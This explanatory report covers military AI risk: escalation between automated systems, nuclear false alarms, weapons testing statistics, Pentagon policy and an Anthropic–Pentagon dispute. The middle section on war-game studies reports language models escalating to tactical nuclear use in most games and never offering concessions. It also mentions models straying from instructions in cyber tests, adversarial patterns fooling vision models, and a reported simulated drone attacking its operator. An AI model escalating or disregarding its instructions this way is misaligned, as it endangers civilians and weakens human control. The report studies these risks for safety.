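Suppose two hostile countries each use software to defend a border with jamming, drones and warning shots. Each program measures the other side's last action and responds at 1.2 times its size, because its designers think a slightly stronger response will deter the enemy. The tenth response is about 6.2 times the size of the original action (1.2¹⁰). Both programs work as designed, so an inspector who examined either one alone would find no fault.

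The designers may not have chosen the factor of 1.2. A program that overestimates each attack by 10 per cent and then adds a 10 per cent safety margin responds at 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, times the attack's real size. A false alarm, such as a flock of birds on a radar screen, could also start the exchange, because the first response to it would be real.

What happens depends on both sides:

| Side A responds at | Side B responds at | Size after 10 responses | Size after 20 responses |
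|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| 1.2 times | 1.0 times | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |
| 1.2 times | 0.8 times | 0.8 times | 0.7 times |

The exchange grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. One cautious side can therefore calm it, but only by repeatedly responding with less force than it received. A rival that notices this restraint may exploit it.

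The speed of the responses determines whether anybody can step in. Leaders have ten days to notice a sixfold increase if each response takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second. The growth couldn't continue forever, because real forces would run out of drones or reach limits their designers had set.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

There seems to be no well-documented case of two enemies' military systems escalating in this way, so the usual comparison is with financial markets. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. American regulators at first traced the crash to an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. Its users could have set it to take price and time into account, but hadn't. High-speed trading programs then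 reacted to its sales and to each other, driving prices down further.

This explanation is contested. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. Independent researchers think several causes combined. The crash is therefore an imperfect example of programs escalating by accident, but in every account that Scharre cites, automated trading at least made it worse.

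An automatic pause helped end the crash. A Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Regulators have since expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times.

A trading circuit breaker works because exchanges can stop all traders at once, so no trader has to trust a rival to stop. Opposing militaries have no such exchange, and one that pauses its weapons alone may lose ships while the other side keeps firing. Militaries can still limit their own systems, for example by capping the number of shots a weapon can fire before a person must approve more. Such a cap does little harm on peacetime patrols, when most alarms are probably false, but could lead to heavy losses during a real missile attack.

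### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, people had to deal with dangerous false alarms from automated systems. In three well-known cases, computers reported a nuclear attack that wasn't happening.

| Date | False warning | What failed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Data from a test scenario entered the live American warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack |
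| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip put 2s in place of 0s in American warning messages | The sensors showed no attack, and displays at different command posts disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches | The officer on duty judged that the warning was a mistake |

American forces had already begun to react in both cases. Fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. Soviet observers who noticed this couldn't have known that a test scenario or a faulty chip was the cause, and might have put their own forces on alert, which would have repeated the border example with nuclear weapons involved.

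The Soviet officer in 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He reported a malfunction instead, because he thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. It isn't clear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but relations were very tense, and some Soviet leaders feared that a forthcoming NATO exercise would be cover for a surprise attack.

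In the two American cases, the officers had a second source of information that did not share the fault, so they could have followed a fixed procedure. Petrov relied more on his judgement about what an enemy would plausibly do. Engineers could program a computer to doubt a five-missile attack, but only if they thought of that case beforehand. Petrov's reasoning could also have been wrong, since an enemy might start with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

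These three cases do not show that people reliably catch such errors. Even if each false alarm had a 60 per cent chance of leading to disaster, there would be a 6 per cent chance of surviving all three. People have also caught many lesser alarms, which is somewhat reassuring, but those gave them less reason to panic. In all three cases, people also had a few minutes to think, which faster weapons and automated responses could take away.

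### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have begun testing how AI models would behave in this sort of crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run the military and foreign policy of simulated nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

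Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

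At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

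Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in only one of the three cases where it occurred. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into all-out war. The simulation is realistic in an important way, because a real enemy would also see the explosion but not the intention.

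Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The 95 per cent figure probably reflects the rules as much as the models. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because of its restraint. The models also received descriptions of their leaders, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. It is still worrying that no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing, although a player who wanted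 to win under these rules would have had little reason to choose one.

### A different test and a different result

No exact replication of Payne's games seems to have appeared, but Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a very different method to test eight models, including GPT-5.2. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options.

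The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The gap between 2 per cent and 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, which makes about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³²). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way each side's moves provoked the other. A model that almost always gives restrained advice could still contribute to a nuclear war if leaders kept asking it what to do next.

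The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that advice at least once. An officer who already wants to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommends it.

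Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising some countries than others, in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences like this may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

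### From simulated play to real advice

These experiments are poor predictors of how often a model advising a real military would recommend escalation. The military would give its model classified information, its own instructions and perhaps extra training, and a person would read the answer. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would be. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another set of experiments, explicitly avoids claiming that models behave like human leaders or states.

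The best comparison with people is an older study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave models and national-security experts a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes in the scenario.

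The experiments are better evidence that a model's advice can change for bad reasons. A military staff would want to know if its model became much more aggressive when somebody mentioned a deadline, or answered the same question differently the second time. The staff can test for this by asking the same question repeatedly and varying details that shouldn't matter.

Some of the behaviour may also be fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports "promising initial results" from two simple interventions in a 14-day war game. But that experiment used one small model without safety training, so the interventions might have less effect on a larger model that already had safety training.

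### Hotlines and agreements between states

A hotline lets one government explain an accident before the other reacts to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if there was an accidental or unauthorised nuclear incident, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects.

A hotline is much less useful for deciding whether a missile warning is real. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have called Washington in 1983, but an American denial would have told them little, just as a denial tells a state little after a cyber intrusion. A call can help more after a small accident, when there is time to share records or for the responsible side to visibly stop its weapons.

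On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios and Reuters reported. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The channel would be more useful to their militaries if they agreed beforehand on what counts as an incident, who answers and what records each side would share.

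Agreements can also govern how weapons behave when they meet. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks against each other's ships. A similar agreement could require autonomous boats to keep a minimum distance from foreign warships. The other side could check compliance by watching the boats, without seeing their code.

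Checking limits on the software itself is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control, but that countries could still use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

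According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges are useful, particularly against a system that could launch by itself, but they don't stop AI from influencing the warning a leader receives or the options presented. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces relies on AI to analyse incoming information and includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications.

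### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Member states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

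More than 100 states wanted a treaty on limiting autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States didn't support binding rules either.

The result is still more than a promise to keep talking. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, though not on its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity and wants states to ban autonomous weapons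 that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

A ban on unpredictable weapons could reduce the danger of escalation between systems, but only if states test how their weapons interact with others. Each program in the border example is predictable on its own, because it always responds at 1.2 times the size of the last action. The sixfold increase appears only when the two programs face each other. A state reviewing its own weapon can't run the enemy's software, but it could at least test the weapon against various simulated opponents, including a copy of the same weapon.

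## What testing can show before deployment, and why flawed systems pass

The Aegis and Patriot systems went through years of official trials before the accidents of 1988 and 2003. Trials can miss a dangerous fault, and a military can also find a fault and field the system anyway. How much a clean test result proves depends mostly on how many trials there were and how closely they resembled real use.

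### How many trials are enough

A weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target each time someone uses it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). So 100 clean trials are very weak evidence that a weapon fails less often than 1 in 1,000 times. For strong evidence, testers need enough trials that a weapon with that failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once.

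If a weapon's chance of failure in each trial is p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A weapon with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
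|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days at ten trials a day. If the weapon fails once during testing, the total rises to about 4,700 trials.

A weapon that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing this test's 3,000 trials without a failure. A programme manager with a deadline has an obvious reason to prefer a shorter test.

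The rule also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that elected representatives and regulators used to decide this for dangerous technology, and that AI companies are now deciding it for military AI. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the atomic bomb project who later proposed that nuclear power should expose people to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Directive 3000.09 makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the department doesn't seem to have published any numbers.

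Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, since every copy of a model can have the same fault, one that soldiers are unlikely to share. But a commander choosing between a soldier and a machine still has to compare them.

### New conditions and new versions

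The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the uses that follow. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 trials, 2,970 in clear weather and 30 in snow. For that mixture of weather, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. In a winter war, the army would have to rely on the 30 snow trials, and the failure rate in snow could still be nearly 1 in 10.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and ten types of target make 200 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would require 600,000 trials. Testers can assume that some combinations behave alike, but that assumption is harder to justify for a model trained on images than for an engine.

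The Pentagon has long graded new technology by "technology readiness level", from 1 to 9. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose adding separate checks on the data, the operators' training, the oversight of the system and how well its behaviour matches what commanders want. They acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how close that match must be.

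The trials also have to be independent of each other. Three thousand frames of video from one flight show the same vehicles in the same light, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 flights would.

An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions the system faces. A paint pattern that fools the software might occur naturally in one scene in a million and never appear in testing, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every roof.

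Simulators can run millions of trials of a weapon cheaply. Those trials measure how often the weapon fails in the simulator, so testers need to repeat some in the field to see whether the results agree.

After a software update, the old trials count as evidence only where the new version behaves like the old one. Retraining a model to recognise tanks in snow, for example, may also change how it classifies objects in the desert. Engineers can replay recordings of earlier trials through the new software within hours, which catches many faults, but only in the situations recorded. If full trials take 300 days and a new version comes out every month, an army that installs each version on release will always be using one that hasn't completed them.

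### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three to approve them before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment "substantially differ" from those already approved. This rule covers updates and new theatres, but someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

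The directive exempts weapons from the senior approvals if they defend bases, ships and other crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, an operator supervises them, and they target objects and not people. They still need ordinary testing. Aegis and Patriot seem to fit this description, so the kind of autonomous weapon with the best-documented fatal accidents appears to be exempt from the strictest review.

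According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 added a flowchart and a working group, which made the review process much clearer without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The Pentagon won't comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

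The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would limit unintended harm to Americans and allies while revising the policy so quickly. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

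British rules are broader. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to the ministry's AI in general, including software that ranks targets. Teams must assess each system's risks and plan how to test it throughout its life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do.

Separately from testing, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews depend on test results, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them. It isn't clear when a retrained model counts as a new weapon.

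### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge its trials. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said some of its work was redundant and the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own trials, but there are now far fewer independent reviewers to notice when a trial is too easy.

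Deadlines have also become shorter. Under an AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, the department should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Thirty days may be enough to test a model that summarises documents on a server, since testers can run thousands of trials a day, but it is far too short for field trials of a weapon.

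NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Agencies must prioritize research on these qualities and submit standard test methods within 120 days. The memorandum defines "robustness" as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard, and the Pentagon's main independent test office now has about half as many people as before to check whether systems meet it.

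Hegseth went further for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order he signed on 28 September 2026:

- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Approvers must use existing test results from other services when commanders face the same threat.
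- If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

Much of this is sensible, because repeating an identical test wastes time, but the same threat can appear in very different surroundings. A system that distinguishes drones from birds over a desert base may do much worse beside a harbour full of gulls, and a commander who reuses the desert results needs somebody to check whether they apply there. Hegseth later issued a "corrected copy" of the order, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

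Hegseth also wants a new command for autonomous warfare, partly because the acquisition system doesn't keep pace with technological change, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Project Agincourt, the effort to prepare for the command, will try out a buying process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that a Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests. The same command would then seek the weapons and judge their trials, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid in 1983.

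MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models and datasets they used. These records could help testers work out which earlier test results still apply after an update.

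### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic wouldn't allow the model to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was about civil liberties, but its main stated reason for the limit on weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be vital for defence, and said the Pentagon hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

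The Pentagon's argument was mainly about authority. Officials said they didn't want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This concern was reasonable because a company that can restrict a model during a war could endanger the troops who depend on it. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, C4ISRNET reports. The ruling concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so it doesn't establish how well Anthropic's model works.

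The dispute was therefore only partly about reliability, and it produced no evidence on that question. Neither side published a failure rate for Claude in a weapon. Anthropic's caution still seems right on the public evidence, because its own and other companies' models have strayed from their instructions in cyber tests. The company also stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, so it had a financial reason to claim that Claude was reliable enough for weapons.

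The Pentagon's position may change, because its April 2026 targeting doctrine says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. Just Security finds no reports that the US military has authorised a completely autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct statement that it hasn't deployed one.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have barred Claude from the Maven Smart System, where people approve the targets. A model too unreliable to attack by itself can still put the wrong building on a target list.

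NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower. It targets companies with a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with the policy, and it allows waivers of up to a year. Even so, a company that thinks its model isn't ready for use in a weapon now has a strong reason not to say so.

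### Ding's argument about acquisition

Some faults survive because testers find them after the design has become too expensive to change. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that this is a major cause of military software accidents. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds the program, and its operators try it only near the end. Perrow's theory and the research on high-reliability organisations mostly deal with systems already in service, whereas Ding looks at decisions made years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage.

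In Ding's account, late feedback causes accidents in three ways. Contractors build confusing controls because they don't know what operators need in combat. Nobody discovers that operators will use the system in ways its designers didn't expect. And when testers do find a fault, the army often accepts it. John Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot, recalled an early set of controls so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings. "They had already spent all this money on it, and so they fielded it," he said.

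The clearest example of unexpected use is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it couldn't store one tenth exactly in binary and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

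Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction. According to Ding, they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Three thousand trials of a few hours each would have missed the error, because every restart reset it to zero.

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain found its steering system hard to understand. On 21 August 2017 the ship turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the system to backup mode, in which sailors at different stations could take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Touch screens had replaced the mechanical throttles, so the sailors couldn't feel what the controls were doing.

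Ding traces these features to a programme that began with a Northrop Grumman contract in 2008. The Navy's experts on how people use machines had no part in modernising the system. Operators used to disable the touch screen to avoid turning the ship by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The captain had got used to backup mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automatic functions, and that mode removed built-in safeguards. When the Navy finally surveyed its crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

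Exhaustion and poor training also contributed. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but the people responsible for the software kept their jobs. The Navy later decided to add physical throttles, although Ding found no evidence that operators would take part in the redesign.

Ding also applies his argument to the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA, had used similar systems in Vietnam. In the 1970s he argued fiercely for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Government auditors found that the Aegis sea trials were unrealistic because crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of each mock attack. The auditors interviewed people before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so hindsight didn't influence the answers.

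Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run builds programs in short cycles and gets feedback from users throughout. When a surge in flights overloaded the program, its engineers fixed it within 12 hours with help from liaison officers who were in touch with the users.

The Dhahran and McCain cases are persuasive because people who knew about the faults had no effective way to get them fixed in time. The argument is weaker as a general theory, because almost all major military software of that era was developed with the waterfall method, including programs that never caused an accident. If nine in ten systems were developed that way, three accidents picked at random would all involve the method 73 per cent of the time, even if it made no difference. The Kabul case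 is a single 17-day mission, as Ding acknowledges, and the program did break down. It was repaired quickly, but one case can't show that such programs fail less often.

None of the software in these cases used machine learning. The lesson about operators probably applies to machine learning too, because a soldier can tell developers early that the drone will fly in smoke, or that nobody will have time to read a warning. But frequent releases make it harder to collect 3,000 trials of any one version, and Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery suits nuclear command systems. A reasonable compromise for weapons would be to involve operators early and change the software often during development, then freeze it for the final trials.

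### DARPA's robustness programmes

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, which ran from about 2020 to 2024, produced free tools for attacking machine-learning models and measuring how well they withstand attack.

Researchers designed printed patterns to make software see objects that weren't there, then took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places from various distances and angles. It was hard to make the patterns work in these uncontrolled settings, but some did, occasionally even against models their designers hadn't had access to. The researchers also found that software could often flag the patterns as suspicious. They used older civilian models, so the results don't show how easy it would be to fool a current weapon.

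In 2025 DARPA began a successor, SABER, to build a team that attacks the AI in battlefield drones and ground vehicles under realistic conditions. It doesn't seem to have published results yet. This kind of testing can find a rare weakness much faster than random trials, because the testers go looking for it, but it doesn't yield a failure rate. If a skilled team finds nothing in a month, the weapon may be robust, or it may have weaknesses that a better enemy team would find.

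DARPA has also moved its dogfighting software into real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 21 test flights, some of them against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. But even 21 perfect flights would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 7. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the testing, so no single version flew anywhere near 21 times.

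### The cost of waiting

Heavy testing can lead to soldiers' deaths by delaying better equipment. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after a Scud missile hit. If the Army had delivered the software sooner, the Patriot battery might have stopped the missile.

More testing is worth the delay if it would save more lives than fielding the weapon now. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent one of those deaths each month. Six more months of testing would then mean six more deaths from drones. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance the gun has a hidden fault that will make it shoot down a friendly transport aircraft with 50 people on board, and that the tests would find this fault half the time. Testing would save 0.1 × 0.5 × 50, or 2.5 lives on average, which is fewer than six, so the army should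 field the gun now. Near a civilian airport, where the gun might shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board, testing would save 10 lives on average and be worth the delay.

Hegseth's counter-drone order rightly directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. But according to ExecutiveGov's summary, only an official who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation, so an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve.

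Setbacks are also a normal part of development. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that if an Air Force drone really had attacked its operator in a simulation, the right response would have been to fix the drone, not abandon the project, because tests are meant to find such behaviour. He also recalls six F-22 fighters whose navigation, fuel and some communication systems crashed when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood worries that if every such error led to calls for cancellation, manufacturers would learn to hide errors, for example by keeping their aircraft away from the date line.

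Wood is probably right about this, and his argument supports more testing and more openness about the results. It doesn't support fielding a weapon with a known fault, and he doesn't claim it does. The F-22s were already in service when they crossed the International Date Line, so the pilots discovered the fault in the air.

An army can often deploy a system in stages rather than choose between a long delay and full deployment. It could first use the anti-drone gun only where no friendly aircraft fly, with a person approving each shot, and widen its use as the evidence improves. A hundred guns that each fire twice a day would produce 3,000 uses in 15 days, far faster than a test range could. Those uses are evidence only about the same software in similar places, and only if units report every failure, including embarrassing ones.

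## The spread of military AI among states and armed groups

An armed force that buys, copies or licenses military AI becomes responsible for testing it, and many of the forces now acquiring it have far fewer testers than the Pentagon. How many forces have such systems is hard to establish because governments and manufacturers often label drones "AI" when they can't recognise anything.

### Ordinary drones and drones that recognise targets

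People choose the targets of most attack drones. A pilot steers the drone by video until it explodes, or it flies to map coordinates entered before launch, as Iran's original Shahed does. Some drones can also lock on to an object the pilot has picked and keep following it if the radio link fails. Hobby drones have been able to follow a person or a car this way for about ten years. An autonomous weapon finds and picks its target by itself.

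A video of an explosion rarely shows which of these happened. Investigators usually need the drone's computer, as they did after the Zaporizhzhia attack, or a statement from the people who built or launched it. Those people may exaggerate the role of AI, since the "AI" label helps to sell drones.

Purchase figures for drones don't necessarily show how many autonomous weapons a state is acquiring. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, which works out at roughly $2,900 each. This description doesn't include any requirement that the drones recognise targets, so the programme could deliver all of them without adding any autonomous weapons.

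### Programmes by country

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities, based on information from 2019 to 2024. Only four of the 12 American systems were in service, compared with 10 of the 14 from other countries. This is probably because American companies and agencies announce projects early, while other countries' systems tend to become known once somebody uses them.

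"In service" also doesn't mean that software has chosen a target in combat. The table combines their list with other public evidence, including cases from earlier sections.

| Country | Weapons and vehicles | Intelligence and decision support | Best public evidence of AI in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ghost Fleet vessels in service, Valkyrie aircraft in development | Maven in service | American officials confirm Maven's use in Iraq, Syria and Iran |
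| China | JARI patrol vessel and Jetank drone carrier demonstrated | ChatBIT language model demonstrated | None found |
| Russia | Lancet and V2U drones in service | None found | Ukrainian findings on the V2U and on drone wreckage |
| Israel | Harpy in service | Lavender and Gospel in service | Officers' accounts from Gaza, which Israel partly disputes |
| Ukraine | Saker Scout drone in service | Palantir's MetaConstellation in service | Intelligence for strikes around Kherson |
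| Turkey | Kargu drone in service | None found | A disputed UN finding from Libya |
| Iran | Ababil-5 and Mohajer-6 drones in service | None found | Use of drones, but not of target recognition |
| India | Border defence robot demonstrated | None found | None found |
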